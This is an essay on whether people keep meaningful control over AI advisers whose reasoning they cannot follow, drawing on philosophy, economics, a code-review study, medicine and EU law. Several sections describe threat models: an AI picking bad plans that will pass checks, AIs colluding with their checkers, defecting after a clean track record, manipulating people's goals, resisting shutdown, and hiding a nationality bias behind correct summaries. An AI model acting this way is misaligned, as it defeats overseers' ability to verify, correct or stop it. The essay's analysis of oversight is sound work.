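Control can mean choosing each action, setting the goals, being able to stop or reverse what is happening, or having one's reasons reflected in what happens. The owner of a cargo ship leaves the steering to the captain but chooses the port and can order the captain to turn back. The captain avoids storms because the owner wants the cargo dry. Few people would say that the owner has lost control of the ship by not choosing each action.

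However, taking part in every action does not guarantee much control. If Hart's chess player always obeys the AI, the AI chooses every move, even though the player moves the pieces.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tie control to reasons and understanding. They write mainly about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, but they intend their account to cover other systems, such as self-driving cars. They argue that a person can be part of a process without controlling it, as when someone's job is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

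Their account sets two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold that person responsible for those effects.

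A system can get good results and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the program had learned to detect snow and would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

The tracing condition can fail even if nobody intends misuse. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume military commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, says the purpose of this kind of control is to avoid responsibility gaps, situations where no moral agent is responsible.

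The account does not require a person to approve each action. Airline pilots normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Part of their responsibility is to check beforehand, or have others check, whether the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. Control also does not guarantee a good result. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack is to blame because they are in control of it.

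By this standard, somebody has to understand what a superhuman adviser can do and where its use may lead, but nobody has to follow the reasoning behind each recommendation. That understanding is easy to get for a chess engine, since the worst it can do is lose a game, but harder for an AI that runs a company, because people find it hard to foresee the possible effects.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

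*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often little real authority over what it does.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects. Neither knows at first what the projects are worth, and each can find out only with effort. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes the project he prefers and she approves it. Approving it is rational because their interests partly agree and a project she picked blindly might be a disaster.

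Leaving out the cost of her own investigation, the superior can expect:

result = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

E is the chance that the superior is informed, and e is the chance that the subordinate is. B is the value to her of the project she would prefer. The number α measures how far their interests agree, as the fraction of B that she can expect from his preferred project. These invented figures use B = 100 and e = 0.9:

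| Chance that the superior is informed | Decisions the subordinate really makes | Superior's result if α = 0.8 | Superior's result if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 86 | 59 |
| 10% | 81% | 75 | 26 |
| 0% | 90% | 72 | 18 |

The superior has the right to decide in every row of the table, but in the last row, where she never investigates, she never uses it to choose anything herself. This does her little harm if her interests and her subordinate's mostly agree, and a lot of harm if they don't. Without investigating, she also has no good way to learn whether they agree. A law that requires a person to approve an AI's decisions guarantees that person only formal authority.

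The table keeps e fixed for simplicity. In the full model, the subordinate puts more effort into finding good projects when the superior interferes less, so losing real authority also has a benefit for the superior. It is unclear whether an AI would respond the same way.

Aghion and Tirole also show that an uninformed superior can keep some real authority by refusing to approve any project until the subordinate supplies evidence that it is not one of the harmful ones. The evidence must be what they call hard information, which she can verify immediately and without effort. If he can offer only his word, she gains nothing by refusing. Similarly, a person advised by a superhuman AI may be able to insist on proof that a plan avoids the danger that matters most, without understanding the rest of the plan.

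Overload and urgency both give subordinates more real authority, because they leave the superior less time to investigate.

### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

Software companies already show what overload does to people who approve an AI's work. Before a programmer's change goes into the product, a colleague usually reviews it and can ask for corrections. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed each month.

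Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. Total changes grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of changes that received | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
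| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 by the end. If the percentages apply to the same months as these totals, the number of changes with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, even though the percentage fell. The number without one rose from 61 to about 245, and the number that no person reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99.

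The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the reviewers probably lost real authority while keeping the right to object. The silent approvals don't prove this, though, because a reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong.

The share of code changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

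The study shows that people can stop examining an AI's work well before they become unable to understand it. It does not show what happens when decisions are beyond people's ability, because the reviewers were short of time and most could presumably have understood the code with more of it. The study covers one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on AI spending, and it reports trends in review without estimating their causes. The company's managers may also have kept full control of what the product was for, which matters if people only need to control the goals.

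### Control of goals without control of means

*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay from the newsletter Working Through AI, describes a future in which it is enough for people to control the goals. Alice runs a company that maintains a superintelligent AI whose work she cannot follow in detail. Each morning a copy of the AI called Bob takes her through interactive models of what the company did overnight, which he has spent the night designing so that she can make the important decisions. She asks questions for a few hours, and together they settle which choices are hers to make.

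The essay's case depends on choosing the right level of description. Alice doesn't need to know how the company's new data centre works, only what it will do to the things she cares about. Similarly, people cannot make most of the products they use, but they can often tell when one doesn't work. The essay says that when people can't judge a result, they have to break the problem down with the AI's help until they can deal with the parts that affect them.

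People do rely on experts this way, but other experts can check those experts' work. A patient who can't judge a surgeon depends on other surgeons who can, and on records of how earlier patients fared. A buyer can tell when a kettle doesn't boil, but needs a laboratory to find out whether its lining slowly releases something harmful. At some point, someone who understands the work has examined it, but nobody could do that for work that is beyond everyone's understanding.

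In Alice's world, AIs take that person's place. AIs from a different company inspect Bob's plans and question him about his intentions. A human official called Charlie also talks to Bob, but the essay concedes that Charlie could never catch an AI that meant to deceive him. AIs also control most of what people know about the outside world, so Alice can judge the effects of her decisions only if the AIs report them honestly. The essay openly assumes that someone has solved the technical problem of making AIs trustworthy. It shows what control could look like afterwards, but gives Alice no independent way to check whether the problem has been solved.

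To control their goals, people also need those goals to remain their own. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, another online essay, argues that a superintelligent AI could predict a person's decision but could not make it for them. If the AI showed someone a proof of what they were about to do, they could make the proof wrong by doing something else. A commenter replies that a person who lights the stove under a kettle controls whether the water boils without directing any of the processes inside the kettle. Similarly, an AI could bring about the decision it wanted by controlling a person's circumstances.

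*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* proposes a test for whether an AI has influenced a person or taken over their decisions. The test is to imagine many ways the person's life might have gone without manipulation. The decisions they would have reached in those lives count as legitimately their own. Nobody could carry out this test today, but it explains why people keep control when an assistant carries out their wishes and lose some when it rewrites those wishes. A commenter points to a slower danger, that people who always defer to an AI may never develop the skills to decide for themselves.

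The remaining protection is the AI's own restraint. In the discussion under *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, one commenter suggests that an AI might be able to manipulate people but be designed not to want to. Alice's world has a similar rule that AIs must not steer people to make people's feedback more predictable. People would then keep their goals because the AI did not manipulate them, and would have little power to resist if it did.

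### The argument that such control exists only in name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot check the plans that matter most. His argument has four parts:

- An AI that is better than people in some field considers options that they don't, so they cannot check all the possibilities themselves.
- Its plans take effect in a world that people only partly understand. They cannot tell by inspecting a plan whether its consequences will be good.
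- The most valuable plans are valuable because the AI knows something that people don't. If people could foresee all of a plan's effects, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.
- An AI that understands its situation can choose what it shows people in order to deceive them.

He concludes that if a plan is powerful enough to save the world, a person cannot establish that it is safe to use by checking it. To illustrate, he imagines showing someone from the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not understand why cold air comes out, because they would not know the physical laws it uses.

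The third part of the argument is too strong if it covers every kind of checking. A person who would struggle to factor 8,633 can easily confirm that it equals 89 × 97. But this check verifies one property of an answer, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned with all the effects of a plan, including those nobody thought to ask about.

The air conditioner also shows that a trial can reveal whether a plan does what its designer promised but miss its other effects. The person from the thirteenth century could not have predicted the cold air but would feel it a minute after someone switched the machine on. Yet engineers who fully understood how the machine worked used certain refrigerants for decades before scientists found that these chemicals damage the ozone layer.

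Hart agrees with Yudkowsky that people will be unable to understand the best decisions, but draws a very different conclusion. He argues that some improvements can't be reached by small steps and require total commitment to a better way of deciding. In the comments, he adds that in the past, a human group with badly mistaken beliefs could destroy itself and other groups would survive. Now that people act globally, such a mistake could kill everyone, and he doubts that people can avoid it if they insist on staying in control.

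The same lack of a safety margin counts against handing control to an AI. If a mistaken group of people could now cause human extinction, so could an AI with mistaken goals. Nobody would be able to correct the AI if people had given it full control.

### When checking is easier than finding

People could escape both conclusions if they could check answers they could not have found. *What Success Might Look Like* states without argument that evaluating an answer is usually easier than generating one. That is true of Fok and Weld's maze, where tracing a highlighted path takes far less work than finding one. Machine-checked proofs and debate between AIs are attempts to make this true of more tasks.

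Two essays draw opposite lessons from the comedy sketch *The Expert*, in which a client asks an engineer for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The engineer explains that this is impossible, but the client doesn't understand him. *What Success Might Look Like* argues that the client should have discussed the company's real goals, such as brand loyalty, and left the drawing to the engineer. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* treats the sketch as an example of what usually happens when people hand over thinking they could not have done themselves. At best, the expert ignores the incoherent request and does what the client needs.

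Both lessons can be right, because stating a goal is different from recognising whether someone has met it. The client could easily have asked for greater brand loyalty. But if sales rose a year later, the client would not know whether the lines had contributed, and an engineer who took the money and drew something useless might get the credit.

Checking can also be harder than finding when the checker has to show that something is absent, because no single example can show that. A person can hide a flaw in a million lines of code by writing one bad line, but a reviewer has to consider every line to certify that the code has no flaws. Similarly, writing a short contract may be quicker than making sure that the other side's long one contains no trap.

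Checking an answer is easier than producing one only if people can say what would count as a good answer. The evidence also has to be short enough to examine, or come in parts that different people can examine separately. Finally, the result has to show up soon enough to matter. Advice about a child's education, for example, may take twenty years to prove right or wrong.

The check must also work against an AI that is good at passing it. If a check catches 99% of bad plans, an honest AI's mistake has a 1% chance of passing. A dishonest AI that can predict the check's results can think of many bad plans and submit one that will pass. If each plan has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one will pass is 63% for 100 plans and over 99% for 500.

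Training on human approval can have a similar effect without any dishonest intention, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. A check's success at catching ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once an AI has learned what passes it.

People could ask other AIs to do the checking, as in Alice's world. Yudkowsky argues, in an objection also published by MIRI, that sufficiently intelligent AIs could cooperate against the people who set them to compete. The AI that wrote a harmful design could promise its checker a share of the gains, and the checker might be able to verify the promise even if no person could. Nobody has shown that today's systems have the abilities this requires, but the possibility means that adding checkers helps only if at least some of them are honest.

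### When a good record is evidence

People who can't check a decision may still trust an AI that has often been right. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* draws on results showing that, under standard conditions, adopting an expert's probabilities as one's own is equivalent to being willing to let the expert decide. Someone who believes everything an AI tells them has therefore in effect handed over their decisions, even if they still formally approve each one.

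*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, proposes that people should weigh an AI's view together with everything else they know. This guards against deferring blindly to a system with hidden errors. It also leaves people some authority over a decision, as long as they know something relevant. On a question far beyond them, they have little to weigh against the AI's answer.

A good record is stronger evidence when the new task closely resembles the old ones. Suppose an AI has completed 300 tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would do this only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably lower. But this calculation applies only to tasks of the same sort. The program that told wolves from huskies also had an excellent record, and testing it on a thousand more photographs with the same backgrounds would not have revealed that it was relying on the background.

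Moving from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot is especially serious because it can remove the AI's reason for being right. Suppose a designer thinks it 80% likely that an AI aims to give correct answers and 20% likely that it aims to give answers people will approve. On tasks where people notice every mistake, both aims lead to the same answers, so even after a thousand correct answers the probabilities are still 80% and 20%. The two aims lead to different answers only on tasks where people can miss mistakes.

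An AI might also behave well until it has more to gain by misbehaving. The discussion around *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* includes the example of an AI that plans to carry out six-month tasks safely and then defect once people let it create its successor. The reply is that people might be able to detect such a plan in the AI's thinking, but if they can't, the AI's record would be perfect until it defected.

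Designers can make an AI's track record more informative by including tasks that seem uncheckable but that they can check later or at great expense. If the AI did as well on these as on tasks that are obviously checkable, that would be some evidence that its performance doesn't depend on being watched. This works only if the AI can't recognise the tasks, and some decisions, such as whether to let an AI design its successor, have no realistic small-scale version.

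Some researchers nevertheless expect that people will have to rely on AIs for most important decisions. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes letting them do virtually all the work of developing better-aligned successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. It recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. People would probably find such systems easier to understand and test than much stronger ones. The post's publisher, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects partial deference to matter well before such a handover. People would defer fully on some tasks, while on others they would keep control measures in place or avoid fully trusting the AI.

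Judging an AI's trustworthiness separately for each kind of decision fits the evidence better than making a single judgement about whether it is trustworthy. A company could let an AI with a long record of scheduling deliveries keep scheduling them, but treat its first merger proposal as coming from an untested adviser.

### Decisions that can and cannot be undone

People need to understand much less in advance if they can reverse a decision afterwards. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can stop the project later, at a cost. Suppose stopping costs the superior 50, and a bad choice of project leaves her either 20 or 100 worse off than her preferred one. She will stop the project only if the loss is 100. She has to recognise a large loss, but she doesn't have to understand the subordinate's reasons.

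Alice's kind of control works fairly well when decisions are reversible. She can state a goal, watch the results and change course. A track record also becomes more informative, because people discover failures and the damage is limited. Yudkowsky's argument is weakest for these decisions, since people can learn from trials what they couldn't have foreseen. An AI that makes 200 decisions a year with a 1% failure rate will fail about twice a year, which is tolerable if each failure sets people back a week.

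If either of those failures could destroy the company, the same record isn't good enough. People can't use trial and error to decide whether to take a step that they can try only once. Setting the right goal doesn't help if the AI then pursues it in a disastrous way. For such decisions people need hard evidence about the danger in advance, and if they can't get it, the safest use of their formal authority is to refuse, although they may then be rejecting an excellent plan.

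A designer can sometimes make an otherwise irreversible decision reversible by trying it on a small scale or keeping the old system running alongside the new one. But people can undo the decision only if someone notices the problem in time and the AI lets them act on it. In *What Success Might Look Like*, people can no longer force AIs to do anything, so they can stop one only if it cooperates. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent design for an agent that would let itself be shut down without trying to cause the shutdown.

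Reversible decisions can also add up to an irreversible one. An engineer can undo any single change to a program. But after a year in which AIs have written most of the changes and people have examined few of them, the company can't go back to last year's version without losing everything added since, and it may have nobody left who understands the current one. He and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their own code.

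### Competition with those who do not wait

Understanding a decision takes time, and competitors may not allow it. Suppose that two companies can each either wait until their people understand an AI's plans or act on them at once. Acting at once leads to mistakes that cost an average of 2. A company that acts at once while its rival waits takes business worth 10 from the rival. The first company's results are then:

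| | Rival waits | Rival acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0 | −10 |
| Company acts at once | +8 | −2 |

The company does better by acting at once, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both act at once and lose 2, even though both still see some value in understanding the decision first. An enforceable rule that made both wait would leave both better off.

The code-review study shows similar pressure inside a company. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to completion. The company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers, not by reviewing faster. Its target counted completed changes without crediting careful review, so meeting it did not show what had happened to review. Individual engineers elsewhere face pressure too. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, reportedly dismissed engineers who did not adopt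 AI tools.

Competition weakens every way of keeping control. It makes decisions urgent, which in Aghion and Tirole's model moves real authority to the subordinate. It shortens the trials from which people could learn, and it rewards those who assume, without testing, that an AI that has done well on one kind of task will do well on another. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that as AIs improve, avoiding deference to them will become uncompetitive and infeasible for more and more decisions. According to Yudkowsky, if an AI developer discovers that its system is dangerous and refuses to run it, a rival may run a similar one two years later.

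*What Success Might Look Like* addresses this problem with an international institution that polices companies whose staff don't try to understand their AIs. The AIs help too. For example, Bob might lodge a complaint if Alice stopped paying attention to his presentations. According to the essay, Alice could neglect her work for a long time without anything going wrong, but the system would probably fail eventually if everybody did so. Such a rule has to apply to all serious competitors, because a company that followed it alone would be in the top right-hand cell of the table.

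Where no such rule exists, people can still choose where to focus their limited attention. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Reviewers who can comment on only 65 of 310 changes could concentrate on those that delete customers' data or move money, and let an AI approve changes to the colour of a button. If an AI sorts the changes, people need to check a sample of those it classed as harmless.

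## Is it acceptable to act on advice nobody understands when others bear the result?

Acting on advice nobody understands can be acceptable if tests show that it gives better results for the people affected, and if those people can still challenge a decision that goes wrong. A doctor may reasonably act on an accurate diagnosis that nobody can explain, but an official who cuts someone's benefits needs more than an accurate system, because the claimant must be able to find out which rule applied and challenge any factual errors. Many laws require a person to oversee the system, but people often can't do this job.

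Hart asked whether his chess player's answer would change if the player were a doctor or a military commander. One difference is consent. A chess player who makes a move they don't understand risks only their own game, but a patient didn't choose the doctor's adviser and usually can't judge it.

### The case for accuracy in medicine

Doctors already use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years, and the reason it helps is still uncertain.

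The argument for letting accuracy decide has three premises:

1. Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, so a plausible account of why a treatment should work is weak evidence that it does.
2. A careful trial can show that a treatment or test works without showing why.
3. A less accurate system harms patients, because it misses diseases and sends healthy people for needless tests.

Hospitals should therefore use whichever system does best in trials, even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

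Medical history supports the first premise. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed that taking more tissue made cancer less likely to return, but trials showed that it didn't. Researchers had good theoretical reasons to expect high doses of certain vitamins to prevent cancer, but they stopped one large trial early because the people taking the supplements were more likely to get cancer and to die.

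An accurate prediction can still lead to a harmful decision. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They were, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction to decide who could go home would have denied asthma patients the care that kept their death rate low.

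Defenders of accuracy can rightly reply that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who needs care. But somebody has to notice that these are different questions. Doctors could notice here because the result contradicted what they knew about asthma. When a superhuman system contradicts them, they may be unable to tell whether it is wrong or has found something they didn't know.

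The most accurate system also doesn't always give patients the best results. Suppose an opaque system is right in 90% of cases and doctors follow it 70% of the time, while an explainable system is right in 87% of cases and doctors follow it 95% of the time. When doctors decide for themselves, they are right 70% of the time. Patients then get the right diagnosis in 84% of cases with the opaque system and 86% with the explainable one. Because of this adherence problem, the opaque system would score higher in a trial without doctors even though it gives patients worse results in practice.

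The case for accuracy holds despite both objections if the trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the system for the purpose in question. This standard is hard to meet because a developer may change an AI system every few months, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. A trial also needs many similar patients, so it can't test a plan that an AI devised for only one patient.

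Accurate predictions can also settle only questions of fact. A system may predict better than any doctor how long a patient will live with and without an operation, but the patient has to decide whether a few extra months are worth the pain. The patient needs to know the likely results of each option to make that decision, but does not need to understand the system's reasoning.

### What two citizens' juries preferred

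van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked members of the public to weigh accuracy against explanation. They studied two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear from experts, discuss a policy question for several days and then vote. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers chose members to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment.

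The jurors compared three systems:

- System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert.
- System B explained them partly and was as accurate as an expert.
- System C gave no explanation and was more accurate than an expert.

They voted on which system organisations should use in each of four settings.

| Setting | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Jurors who thought an explanation very or fairly important |
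|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

Beforehand, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as AI systems improved. Five jurors voted against System C for strokes, so at least 18 of those 23 chose it.

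The votes differed between settings, and the jurors' comments suggest that they cared about what a person could do with an explanation. One juror noted that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors made the diagnosis. A group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order of the balls. Jurors who favoured explanation said it would help people improve their prospects and help others find and correct bias. High stakes can't explain the difference in votes, since a decision in a criminal case can be as serious as a stroke.

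Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, and the two juries disagreed about recruitment. The Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. The organisers also told jurors how accurate each system was, whereas a real patient would have to trust that the stated accuracy was right.

In a survey experiment, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, people used a slider to set the balance between accuracy and being able to understand the system for five uses of AI. They too valued understanding but gave priority to accuracy. Both studies presented the trade-off as given, but it isn't always so large. The translator model that rewrote maths solutions, for example, lost almost no accuracy.

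### Government by systems nobody can follow

A patient can usually refuse a treatment, but a citizen can't refuse a tax bill or a prison sentence. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that good results alone don't give a government the right to impose such decisions. By algocracy he means government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. His argument runs as follows:

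1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He adapts the argument from the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Estlund holds that even if experts would govern better, they would have to justify their rule in terms that other people can understand.

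Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space. The workers know this is done for efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks knowing the purpose is not enough when a government uses force. Taxpayers should not be satisfied to hear that a system is good at finding tax evaders. They should be able to examine the factors it relies on, though they don't need to understand the software in detail.

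One objection to the first premise is that governments already make many decisions that few citizens can follow, such as how to set interest rates. If this made a decision illegitimate, hardly any modern government would be legitimate. Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts, but he regards this as a compromise to improve on, and he expects algorithms to widen the gap between experts and everyone else. That is a reason to regret a wider gap, but it doesn't show at what point a government loses its right to decide. Danaher also counts both results and procedures towards legitimacy and opposes dismantling useful systems, so his own view implies that large enough benefits could outweigh opacity.

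Another objection is that opacity is wrong only because of its consequences. People who can't understand a decision may be unable to appeal it or tell whether officials broke the law. If other arrangements protected them, it is unclear what would still be wrong. Danaher's first premise is more convincing if it requires only that people can challenge public decisions and change the rules behind them, even if they can't follow every step.

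### A right to know the rules

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) works out what people would need in order to do that. In one of her examples, Washington, D.C., adopted a complex and secret model to rate its teachers and used the ratings when deciding whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain why their colleagues had lost their jobs.

Vredenburgh says that people have an interest in being able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives so as to meet those rules, and get mistakes corrected. She calls this informed self-advocacy. Her argument for a right to explanation has four premises:

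1. This interest is weighty when an institution has power over people and they can't avoid dealing with it.
2. Opaque decisions threaten the interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh defends the third premise against the objection that evidence of unfair treatment might serve people just as well. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, and Behm's father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it, because nobody would have told them why the test was supposed to matter.

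The cost of explanations is a bigger problem. A brief explanation may be too vague to use, while a detailed one for each person would be expensive to write and hard to read. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only an explanation of the general rules behind a decision and the reasons for them, and providing free experts to help people use it. Indiana's welfare claimants once had such help from caseworkers, who could tell them which signature was missing from a form. After the state automated the process, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call.

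General rules help only if they describe the decision fairly accurately. A superhuman system may be accurate because it uses thousands of details that no short rule captures. A simplified rule would then mislead people, and limiting the system to what a rule can express would make it less accurate. *No right to an explanation* concludes that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh replies that the right should sometimes rule out opaque systems. If a decision imposes a serious harm, or concerns something people are entitled to, they must have a chance to learn how to comply. If it distributes a benefit such as a job, a vaguer explanation may be enough, as long as it leaves all applicants equally well placed.

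Her argument is strongest for penalties and entitlements. People can't deliberately obey a rule that nobody can state, so it is unfair to punish them for breaking it, however accurate the system is. The argument is much weaker for a stroke diagnosis, which doesn't depend on whether the patient has complied with a rule.

The jurors' vote on kidneys is harder to reconcile with this argument. Patients compete for kidneys, so they have an interest in knowing how a hospital chooses among them, yet 33 of 36 jurors chose the system that gave no explanation. As a compromise, the hospital could publish a general rule, such as giving each kidney to the patient in whom it should last longest, and use an opaque system only to estimate how long it would last.

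### Objecting without following the reasoning

An explanation that reproduces a system's reasoning may be useless to someone who wants to contest the result. An engineer with a complete list of a neural network's internal numbers could repeat a bank's loan decision exactly, but the list would not help a rejected applicant. The sentence "We recorded your income as £14,000, and the minimum is £18,000" reveals little about the software, but an applicant who earns £20,000 can respond with a payslip.

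Vredenburgh describes an Australian algorithm that looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It assumed that people earned their annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could contest false debts without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

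This kind of explanation can miss a hidden reason. The model that reviewed invented loan applications gave correct figures in its summaries while deciding by nationality, so a rejected applicant would have found no error to point out. Comparing results across groups can reveal such a pattern. A US hiring guideline treats a hiring rate for one group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, and the employer may have to justify its method.

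People can object in a similar way to advice that nobody understands. Suppose an AI advises a city to close a bridge to cars, based on a traffic model nobody can follow. Residents can still say that ambulance times matter more than average journey times, that the model used an old map, or that one district will bear all the inconvenience. The city can answer each of these points without explaining the model. But if residents say that the plan won't work, the city can only cite the AI's record or close the bridge for a month as a trial.

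### The legal compromise

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight and explanation for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

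- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

They don't have to understand how the system reached each result.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. It applies when a decision relies on a high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and in that person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is closer to Vredenburgh's general explanation than to a reproduction of the system's reasoning. The right covers most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and credit, but not AI that is high-risk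 only because it is part of a product such as a medical device. In that respect the law resembles the jurors, who demanded less explanation in medicine.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the oversight duty will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

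It is less clear whether anybody can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, so the article applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right concerns only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that define those systems.

### When overseers cannot do the job

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and found two flaws. First, people often cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty systems seem safe and help agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm, because they can blame the person who approved a bad decision.

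Outside government, the overloaded code reviewers and the radiologists who worked with a more accurate AI seem to have had similar trouble. Supporters of a law that puts a person in charge of an AI need to show that the AI makes fewer mistakes with an overseer than without one.

An overseer may even add mistakes. Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. The overseer corrects 10 of these but also overturns 20 decisions that were right. Mistakes rise from 50 to 60, even though the office has complied with a rule that somebody must be able to overrule the system.

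Green proposes making the institution responsible instead of the individual overseer. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification democratically. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't itself require an agency to run an experiment with its overseers. With such an experiment, the benefits office would find the problem before the system went live. It could then allow staff to reopen a case only when the claimant supplied new facts.

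Public approval would also answer part of Danaher's objection, because citizens would help choose the procedure even if they couldn't follow its decisions. Most of them would still depend on experts to judge the algorithm, but evidence that more claimants received the right payments would be much easier for them to judge than how the algorithm worked.

Green's proposal suits decisions that an agency makes thousands of times. A government that asks an AI how to respond to a new epidemic may have no time for a trial or a public review. Its officials would then have neither tested results nor an explanation to offer the people affected. They should admit this, and they have a strong reason to prefer a measure they can withdraw, even if the AI rates an irreversible one more highly.
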